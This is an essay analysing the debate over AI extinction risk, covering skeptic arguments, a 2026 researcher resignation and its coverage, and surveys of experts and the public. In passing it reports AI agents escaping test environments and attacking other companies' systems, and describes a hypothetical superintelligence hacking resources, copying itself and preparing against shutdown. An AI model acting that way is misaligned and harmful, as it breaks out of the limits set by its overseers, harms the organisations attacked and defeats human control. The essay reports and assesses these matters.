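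Much of this is true, and useful to a regulator. Better testing, clearer instructions and tighter control of dangerous materials would prevent many disasters, whatever one thinks of superintelligence. But a critic can describe a disaster with no obvious human failing behind it, such as one that results when separate teams each make a harmless advance and the combination turns out to be dangerous. If the defender replies that failing to foresee this was itself a human failing, then every technological accident counts as one, and the premise becomes something like Shackel's Troll's Truism, too trivial to show what anyone should study. People also might not be able to correct their failings well enough, and working out which ones matter most might require studying the scenarios the argument sets aside.

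According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, a hostile superintelligence is possible, but people would have many chances to stop it. They could choose not to build it, keep control of its electricity and chips, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Pinker's advice in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk from AI, mainly because malicious people might misuse it.

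Swoboda and his colleagues separate the chances to prevent a catastrophe before anyone builds a superintelligence from those that come after. They think the later ones are nearly useless, because a superintelligence could hack its way to resources, copy itself to other computers and prepare for an attempt to shut it down. This reply depends heavily on how "superintelligence" is defined. If it means something that outplans people at everything, then by definition it will outplan the people trying to shut it down. An off switch and a locked laboratory could still be very useful against a system that is better than people at some things and worse at others.

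Pinker is right that people could decline to build a dangerous machine. That option is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and then agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. Pinker's point is reassuring only if there is some reason to expect that people will decline.

### From "firms gain from fear" to "firms invented it"

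AI companies may profit from frightening people, and some critics conclude that this is where the fear came from. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, the journalist Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with future dangers, which makes present harms look small. He points out that the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 did not pause, and that von der Leyen, after repeating the extinction warning that September, praised voluntary rules designed by American companies.

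This is decent evidence that companies found the warnings useful. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that they noticed the story's power and "pushed ahead" than that they plotted it in secret. He also writes that official documents from before 2023 left societal collapse out of their lists of AI risks, and readers could easily infer that companies got the idea into later documents. But a White House report from October 2016 had already described superintelligent machines escaping human control, though it advised that this concern should have little effect on policy.

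Researchers discussed AI risk long before OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines in 1965, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) cites a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, a report from a panel on long-term AI futures that the main American AI society convened in 2009, and Alexander's May 2015 survey of AI researchers' worries.

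Serazio claims only that a warning can double as advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it. His own research complicates this a little. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, so when companies pay for advertising, they seem to sell help with everyday tasks. The warnings might still impress investors, the audience he has in mind when he mentions the trillion-dollar stock market flotations that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning.

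Critics disagree about why AI companies talk about extinction. Kayser-Bril thinks they do it to escape regulation. Andreessen thinks they do it to obtain regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors, and he compares them to the bootleggers who grew rich when America banned alcohol. Both could be right about different companies, but if the same warning can be taken as proof of either motive, it is weak evidence for both. Internal memos, like those that eventually exposed the tobacco companies, would be much stronger evidence.

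Testimony from insiders is evidence against the claim that warnings about AI are marketing. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Hinton wrote that he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. In 2024, whistleblowers at OpenAI complained to the American financial regulator that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks, which would make little sense if it wanted to spread fear. Andreessen himself writes that the true believers would pass a polygraph, although he then says that anyone with a salary or a grant for spreading alarm is probably a "bootlegger", his term for someone who stands to profit. The same standard would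 cast doubt on his own assurances that AI is safe, because he invests in AI companies.

Salvaggio is better than most at separating whether people are sincere from whether they are right. He describes the people he met at AI risk conferences as well-meaning experts, certainly not frauds, but still thinks they are mistaken.

### From "slow to spread" to "nothing to worry about"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful case against alarm in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use the products, and reorganising work around them. Each stage moves at its own pace, and a breakthrough in one speeds up the next only a little. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.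 Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous adopt new tools even more slowly. So Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades rather than years.

The word "normal" in *AI as Normal Technology* invites misunderstanding, much as the title *AI 2027* does. Many people would take it to mean unremarkable, but Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they say near the start that "to view AI as normal is not to understate its impact". They worry about accidents, misuse, mass surveillance, inequality and the concentration of power, and they want governments to make society more resilient to them. But they regard a catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong aims as the most speculative risk, and they argue against drastic measures to prevent it.

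Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor clarified their "AI as Normal Technology" thesis in a September 2025 guide, explaining that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. That November, they and *AI 2027* authors published a list of points on which they agreed, including that nobody has solved the alignment problem and that a strong form of AGI, if built and deployed in the near future, would not be a normal technology. Their forecast is therefore conditional, and anyone who cites it as showing that AI will always be manageable leaves out the condition.

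Others take broader reassurance from the slow pace of change. *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), from his firm a16z, summarises his view that "the messy reality of 8 billion people" makes both utopians and doomers "too optimistic about the pace of change". That is a reasonable reply to someone who expects mass unemployment by next summer, but a poor one to someone who worries about losing control of an AI system, because a system can do damage before it is widely adopted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did so while taking a test.

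So far the evidence fits the modest claim that AI will be adopted slowly. Radiologists still have jobs, and workplaces did not fill with AI agents in 2025. Todd's scorecard is also consistent with the claim, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's abilities to advance faster than its use. Software fits less well. Programmers can easily test code and undo their mistakes, and at Anthropic the tools went from helping with the code to writing nearly all of it within a few years. A finance minister planning retraining schemes can reasonably start from a forecast of slow adoption, but the forecast doesn't help a regulator decide whether a laboratory may let AI agents run its experiments overnight, because that laboratory has already adopted them.

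## One warning and its coverage, September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months and posted his reasons on X. He had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI. Two days after he posted, the post had over 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Both alarmed and dismissive writers retold it. The original is short and public, so anyone can check what each writer changed.

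### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

Coxon wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Taken literally, this is a report that other people believe a catastrophe is possible. He gave no probability. The date is imprecise, though the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) took it to mean 2030.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon responded, "Jacob is correct here". Samuel Marks, a colleague, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", which is a wider claim than extinction alone. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". These responses are good evidence that safety researchers at Anthropic hold the belief, but much weaker evidence that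 it is true, because colleagues who read the same papers and talk every day have not reached their views independently.

The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes another line from Coxon's post, that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People can believe something without taking it to heart, so Coxon did not contradict himself, but the phrase "the people building AI" hides a difference he had noticed between companies.

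Coxon also made bolder claims in his own voice. He wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", which ranks AI above nuclear weapons. He also predicted that AI systems "will soon" be superhuman and able to "hack anything", because progress had been rapid and was not slowing. That is a reason to expect AI to get better at hacking, but it is far from enough to show that AI will be able to hack anything.

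Hubinger put a number on the risk, writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Both men used "decade", but Hubinger's ends in September 2036, about six years after Coxon's. If the risk were exactly 10% over Hubinger's decade and the same every year, about 4.4% would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger did not say how he thinks the risk is spread over the decade. He added, as NDTV reported, that the risk from present models is low. He worries instead about a superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

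### How the claim changed

Axios published *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* the next morning. Gary Marcus published his rebuttal on 10 September. The computer scientist Cal Newport responded the day after the resignation with *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, and Philip Ball followed in the magazine Prospect on 7 October.

| Version | Whose claim | Verb | Likelihood | Date |
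|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | People building AI | "believe" | "could" | End of the decade |
| Hubinger's figure | Hubinger alone | "personally think" | Above 10% | Within ten years |
| Axios, headline | "Anthropic insiders" | "warn" | "could" | None |
| Axios, summary | Three Anthropic researchers | "warning" | "could" | "this decade" |
| Marcus, title | Marcus | Denies | "is not going to" | By 2030 |
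| Newport, title | Anthropic | "threatened" | None | None |
| Ball, title | Ball | Denies | "not" | None |

The Axios summary gave Coxon's date to all three researchers, though Hubinger had written of ten years and Marks of "the next few years". It also changed "believe" to "warn". Coxon was certainly warning people, but "warn" makes it easier for readers to skip the question of whether the belief is well founded. Further down, the article told readers that "nobody is warning AI is an imminent high-level threat", which is hard to reconcile with either "this decade" or "the next few years".

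The coverage also misattributed claims. In *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), a seven-minute PBS News Hour interview, the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar changed Hubinger's "I personally think" to "We think". The presenter, Geoff Bennett, then attributed Hubinger's estimate of a "roughly 10 percent chance" to Coxon, who had given no figure in the post. To their credit, Bennett explained that nobody meant a murderous chatbot, and Ramkumar said that the researchers were not necessarily calling the outcome highly probable.

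The headline of Williamson (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, puts quotation marks around a phrase that combines Coxon's verb with roughly Hubinger's time frame, but the article itself quotes Coxon correctly.

Some coverage weakened the claim. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that researchers "publicly acknowledged" a "non-zero chance" of extinction in the next decade. One in a billion is a non-zero chance, so the phrase is much weaker than Hubinger's figure, although "acknowledged" presents what remains of the claim as an established fact. PBS reported on its website that "some" people working on AI believed it could "threaten human life", which might mean far fewer deaths than extinction would. The British radio station Gaydio reported a more than 10% chance that "AI could kill all humans". Read literally, that is the chance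 that extinction is possible, rather than the chance that it happens.

Some coverage was careful. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* told readers that Hubinger "gave a personal estimate, not a company forecast", and that a subjective probability for an unprecedented event is not a measurement. It added that many serious researchers put the figure far lower. It also made small errors, calling Hubinger an "executive" and his reply to Coxon "unprompted". Nolan wrote that colleagues had confirmed "some" of Coxon's assertions, and that Marks was posting in a personal capacity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) kept Hubinger's qualifier "I personally". These details took little space, and The Next Web made its main distinctions in a couple of sentences.

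Headlines that alter claims are easy to collect after a story this large, but the collection cannot show how often journalists alter claims. Measuring that would take a random sample of the coverage, including the accurate reports.

### Rebuttals of a stronger claim

Marcus opens by saying that Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus's title denies the stronger claim that AI is going to kill all humans by 2030, which neither Coxon's post nor Hubinger's reply had predicted. Someone who accepted a 10% risk by 2036 would also think Marcus's title at least 90% likely to be true. CNN's summary of the interview, which The Daily Wire reproduced, mentioned neither a date nor extinction.

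The essay is more careful than its title. Marcus defends Coxon against false stories about his career, then criticizes the case for extinction for missing a step. Even a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over would need some way to kill everyone, and Marcus has never seen anyone on Coxon's side give a sophisticated explanation of how it would. That is a good reason to lower the probability of extinction, and he concludes that readers needn't worry about this scenario. But his reassurance covers only the years to 2030, less than half of Hubinger's ten years. Within a month, Marcus was also warning on television that AI would lead to deaths, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

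Newport's title changes more because it describes a threat, which is a declaration that you will harm someone, usually to get something from them. Hubinger and Marks said they feared a disaster, and Anthropic had not responded to the resignation. Newport also writes that the staff "declared that they have no interest in stopping", but the posts he quotes contain no such declaration, and Coxon had just stopped.

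In the body of the article, however, Newport narrows the claim. He says that Hubinger is "really referring to" AI agents that have hacking tools, few safeguards and days of unsupervised running time, like those in the summer's attacks. His remedy, to stop making such agents more powerful, may be sensible, but Hubinger's stated worry was a future superintelligence. Newport gives this real disagreement only one sentence, saying he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are so uneven.

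Ball quotes Coxon accurately and restates Hubinger's estimate correctly. He objects to the framing, which he says the AI industry has imposed. He also has a point about how readily commentators trusted the people who build AI. When Hinton endorsed Hubinger's figure on the BBC's Newsnight, the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked what the figure was based on. Doubts about the source of an estimate are a reason to trust it less, but they do not provide a lower estimate. Ball's title, "We're all going to die, but not from AI", is justified only if the probability of dying from AI is close to zero.

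### How one in ten sounds

Much of the public shock came from the 10% figure. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that a 10% "p(doom)", or probability of doom, can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while people outside hear a safety alarm. The article compares this to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

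The comparison is fair in that a passenger who learns that the 10% is only a worried engineer's guess will not feel much better about boarding. But it is misleading because Boeing can base its estimates on decades of flights, while nobody has any record of superintelligences. The same article sets Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction beside Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly". These numbers don't measure the same thing, because Amodei's phrase could cover disasters that most people survive.

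### Availability cascades

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how a fear can grow through repetition. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily it comes to mind. Each time somebody voices the fear, it becomes easier to recall and seems more plausible, so more people voice it. Some take other people's alarm as information, and others go along to avoid looking callous or foolish. Campaigners sometimes start such cascades deliberately, and Kuran and Sunstein think the results can be good or bad for society. They proposed insulating civil servants from sudden public demands and giving people an accessible scientific database about risks.

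Lichtenberg applied the idea to Coxon's post, along with the related idea of an information cascade, in which people sensibly copy others instead of relying on their own judgment. Suppose, for example, that each person has a private clue about whether a warning is sound, and that each clue is right two times in three. People give their opinions in turn, and each hears the earlier ones. If the first two call the warning sound, a third person whose own clue points the other way has two clues against one, and agrees with them. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a thousand people may endorse the warning without adding anything to what the first two knew.

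The first two clues are both wrong one time in nine and both right four times in nine. When they conflict, the process in effect starts again with the next person, so one crowd in five eventually settles on the wrong answer. If the thousand people had written down their own clues before hearing anyone else's, a majority vote would almost never be wrong.

A view on X is not an endorsement, but earlier warnings suggest that reach depends on more than evidence. By Lichtenberg's count, Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026, with a warning that "the world is in peril", drew about one million views in two days. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg overstates the likeness when he calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, because the line he quotes is about safety culture, not extinction. Hinton, who is far more eminent than Coxon,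 gave odds at least as high as Hubinger's minimum but had less effect.

Reach is evidence for a warning only if true warnings spread more widely than false ones. Perhaps they sometimes do, because real incidents make people pay attention. In that case the incidents are the evidence, and anyone who also cites the view count is counting them twice. Wide reach doesn't show that a warning is false either, since true and false alarms can spread in much the same way.

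There are several explanations for why this post spread. Coxon credited its timing, soon after the summer's incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. Ramkumar stressed that Coxon was quitting the industry altogether. Coxon also told Axios, for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, which makes it harder to call the post marketing. Lichtenberg emphasises public anger about data centers. All of these factors were present at once, so this one episode cannot show how much each contributed.

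### Effects on politics and opinion

The clearest political effect was in Britain, where a letter documents it. The day after the post, Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, wrote a letter that called for a multinational treaty on AI and cited Hubinger's comments, Gaydio reported. In Washington, Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described alarm among members within three days, and BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reported that growing numbers were calling for regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders is a weaker example of influence because he was already working on legislation to pause AI development.

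Officials reacted differently. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports that people at the Pentagon dismissed the warnings as a recurring panic. Ramkumar told PBS viewers that even those who wanted rules agreed little on what they should be. The post evidently got politicians talking about extinction, but the reports from those first days are too early to show whether it led to any law.

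The post's effect on public opinion is harder to establish. Americans had turned against data centers around February and March 2026, months before Coxon resigned, and Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from before the post in which 64% said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Polls taken afterwards cannot isolate his influence, because OpenAI leaders had issued their own warnings only days earlier and the summer's hacking incidents were still in the news. To measure the post's effect on people's beliefs, researchers would have needed to show it to some people and keep it from others, which was hardly possible once it had 150 million views.

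## What surveys of experts and the public show

Alarmed and dismissive speakers both claim that experts agree with them. Alarmed speakers say that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction, while dismissive speakers say that only 3% worry about it. Both numbers come from real surveys, and both surveys could be accurate because their questions were very different.

### What AI Impacts asked

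The "half" comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2022 the group wrote to people who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 replied. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals and offered them $50 each, and 2,778 replied.

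The 2023 survey asked nearly all respondents about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

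| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, once high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

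The median estimate was 10% for extinction caused by losing control of AI, but 5% for extinction caused by AI in any way. This is odd, because the first is one case of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The difference probably arose because people who guess at a probability tend to choose round numbers such as 5% or 10%, and rarely 7%. If 47% of a group answer 10% or more, the median is 5%, but if 51% do, it is 10%. A gap of four points, which might be chance, was enough to double the median.

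Grace and colleagues write in one passage that 51% of respondents gave "greater than" 10%, and in another that they gave "at least" 10%. "At least" must be correct, because if 51% had given more than 10%, the median would be above 10%, and it is not.

The average answer to the question about AI advances in general was higher, at 16.2%, because some people gave very high answers. A speaker can therefore accurately quote 5%, 10%, 16% or "half" from the same survey.

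### "Half of AI researchers"

Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* traces the popular version of this claim to the 2022 survey round. The technology critic Tristan Harris told audiences that half of AI researchers believed in "a 10% or greater chance that humans will go extinct" from failing to control AI. Max Tegmark wrote in Time that half gave AI "at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction".

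Harris and Tegmark both dropped the words about disempowerment, which turned a claim about existential risk into one about extinction. This matters because nobody knows how the respondents split their 10% between extinction and disempowerment. AI Impacts says in its methods *FAQ* that there is some evidence they put only a small part of it on literal extinction, and concedes that "risk of extinction" can mislead as a shorthand. Both men also chose the question wording that produced the highest median, and Tegmark left out the part about control that made it different from the other wordings.

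Upcarta's rebuttal also overreaches. Upcarta calculates a response rate of 4% because only 162 of the 4,271 people AI Impacts invited in 2022 answered the question about control. But AI Impacts had picked those 162 at random from the people who took the survey, and the true response rate was 17%. The small sample makes the result uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, which is a much milder fault than a 4% response rate. In 2023, 661 people answered the same question, and 51% gave a probability of at least 10%. The word "half" has therefore held up for that wording, but "extinction" has not.

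*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, correctly reports that 48% of respondents to a 2022 survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But the 2023 survey, with nearly four times as many respondents, found 38% on the same question. The page also quotes Hinton from 2024, so it was written after the newer figure was public.

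Journalists both overstated and understated the results. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presents the median of widely scattered guesses as a joint forecast. Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reports that a majority put the chance at 5%, but 58% put it at 5% or more, including some who gave much higher estimates.

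Someone who wants to dismiss AI risk could cite the same survey just as easily. In it, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and 55% of those who answered another question said that people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Of the 68%, however, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

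### How much the estimates are worth

Some researchers suspected that the survey was biased towards alarm from the start. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that AI Impacts has received money from organisations such as Open Philanthropy, which promote effective altruism, a movement known for worrying about AI. If worried people were more willing to reply, the figures would be too high.

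AI Impacts has good answers to the objection that committed campaigners account for the headline figure. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of people who answered any questions finished the survey. Among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, the median was also 5%. Campaigners are unlikely to describe themselves that way.

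But the same result shows that many respondents gave their answers little thought. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that many skilled AI researchers have had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, which is a reason to give less weight to both their low and high estimates.

Wording changed other answers much more than it changed the extinction figures. The 2023 respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047, but they did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, people gave chances of extinction nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that only one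 study has found such an extreme effect, and that someone who means one in a million would be unlikely to write 5%.

Superforecasters, who have good forecasting records, were less worried than AI experts. In the main part of Karger's study, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the experts. Superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress badly, as Todd's scorecard showed, though being wrong about benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean they are wrong about extinction.

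These survey results refute the claim that no serious researcher fears a catastrophe. Thousands of researchers who don't campaign about AI gave it a probability that passengers would not accept for a plane crash. But the results are only weak evidence that the true risk is 5%, or any other number.

### "Only 3%"

"AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?", published in *Nature* in April 2026, reported that 3% of AI researchers had named existential risk as their greatest worry. Intelligibberish, a minor website, soon ran an article titled *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), which left out the word "greatest" and so implied that the other 97% were not worried at all.

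The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site and analysed 4,260 replies. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the 3,718 answers and sorted them into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer.

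Existential risk received 3.4%, but every share was small because there were so many categories. Even malicious use, the most common worry, received only 10.6%. Reading 3.4% as the share of AI researchers who worry about existential risk would also imply that about nine in ten don't worry about malicious use, and that 99.8% don't worry about an international arms race, since geopolitics received 0.2%.

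A survey that asks only for people's greatest worry doesn't measure how much they worry about anything else. If a school asked parents for their biggest concern, most would probably mention teaching or bullying and hardly any would mention fire, but the school couldn't conclude that parents would accept removing the fire alarms. Similarly, a researcher might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and still answer "misinformation" because it is already happening.

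The AI Impacts survey suggests that many researchers do think like this. Respondents rated how much concern each of eleven possible problems deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme". That fits the London survey, where misinformation was among the leading answers. But more than 30% also chose one of those two ratings for each of the other ten problems, including a powerful AI system whose wrong goals cause a catastrophe.

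The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the London team defined its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. All four add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. That total is a maximum, because one answer could count in several categories and some respondents may have meant milder problems.

The team's publicity went further than its data. Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". Further down, she qualifies this herself, writing that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. The academic paper concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology "rather than potential superintelligence". But 51% of them agreed that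 AGI is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The survey left AGI undefined, so some may have meant something modest by it, but the result still suggests that many of them expect something unusual.

Intelligibberish also calls the respondents "the people actually building the systems", but 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and the sample included social scientists who study AI. They answered in June and July 2024. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that this was before reasoning models arrived. It was also long before AI agents broke into another company's systems.

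AI Impacts criticises the London team's survey for its 4% response rate, compared with 15% for its own. The 4% counts only the replies the team analysed, while the 15% counts everyone who answered any question. If both surveys count only the people who finished, the rates are about 5% and 14%, so the gap remains but is smaller.

O'Donovan and colleagues object, fairly, that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. Their open question lets people raise concerns that no questionnaire writer had thought of. In a finding from it that has had much less attention, 5.1% of respondents named hype as their greatest worry, more than named existential risk. Among those who did not think AGI inevitable, the figure was 10%.

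### Newer surveys of experts

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in late 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted after the incidents of summer 2026, but the two surveys are only loosely comparable because the 2023 question was about optimism, not policy, and offered no option to stop.

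*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions in rounds and sees a summary of the others' views between rounds. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. A "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The result sounds more alarming than any figure from AI Impacts, and people who hear it without the definition are likely to think of mass death.

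Survey results depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of a Harvard event a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are likely to be worried already. By contrast, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that nearly all its experts' forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' predictions about superintelligence. The experts and the company heads have both misjudged the pace of progress lately, so the gap does not show which group is right.

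### What the public fears

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same poll, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control.

A Politico poll followed in September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online, of whom 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The article describes these groups together as "about two-thirds", but they total 63%.

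YouGov asked how likely destruction was and Public First asked how great the risk was, so the ten-point difference between their polls doesn't show that fear of extinction rose over the year. Someone who puts the chance of destruction at one in ten may call it both unlikely and a significant risk.

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presented the Politico result as terror, an emotion the question had not measured. Two in five of that majority had chosen only "moderate". People can also be pessimistic about the future without acting frightened. In the YouGov poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

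Answers about policy also vary with the wording. In the Politico poll, 48% chose a pause, on the ground that AI was already "good enough", and 31% wanted development to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, reported that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. Polls on data centers measure a different concern, since people can object to higher electricity bills without having any view about superintelligence. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% worried about higher electricity prices, and polls by Gallup and by The Economist and YouGov in which at least 71% opposed a data center near them.

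The public is more pessimistic than researchers about AI in general. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, and found that 28% of the public but 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The two groups agreed more about the harms, and both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. O'Donovan and colleagues also report that a 2025 Pew Research Center survey found experts more optimistic than the American public, though both groups wanted more regulation.

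### Whom the public believes

In the Politico poll, about half of respondents said that AI leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe their warnings, 26% said the warnings are marketing, and roughly a quarter chose neither. The question covered only the leaders' sincerity, not whether they are right or whether people trust them to do anything about the danger.

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which represents American adults. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support regulation, whether mild, such as slowing AI development, or strong, such as banning some systems. People who trusted AI companies or the technology itself were less likely to support it. People who saw greater risks also wanted more regulation.

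The pattern makes sense, since the government would write the rules and the companies would have to obey them. A loss of trust after an exaggerated claim could therefore push policy either way. Support for regulation should rise if people blame companies for reassuring them too much, and fall if they blame officials for a false alarm. These predictions rest on a correlation, however, and the survey questioned people at only one time, so it can't show that a change in someone's trust would change their vote. People who already want regulation may also think better of the government for that reason.

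### Why a change in the polls has no single cause

Polls measure how much people worry and whom they trust, and they show trends if pollsters repeat the same question. But even a well-designed repeat survey cannot show whether anybody's rhetoric caused a change in trust. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to local elected officials in 2022 and again in May and June 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share expecting AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

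Campaigners and their critics might both attribute this change to the warnings of that spring, but, as with Coxon's post, only an experiment could separate the effect of the warnings from everything else. The Future of Life Institute's letter came out shortly before the second round, and the extinction statement appeared during it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also come out since the first round, so many officials had probably tried a capable chatbot for the first time. Hatz and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT is a likely reason for the wider surge in regulation, but say they can't rule out other influences.

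## Experiments on exaggeration, uncertainty and false alarms

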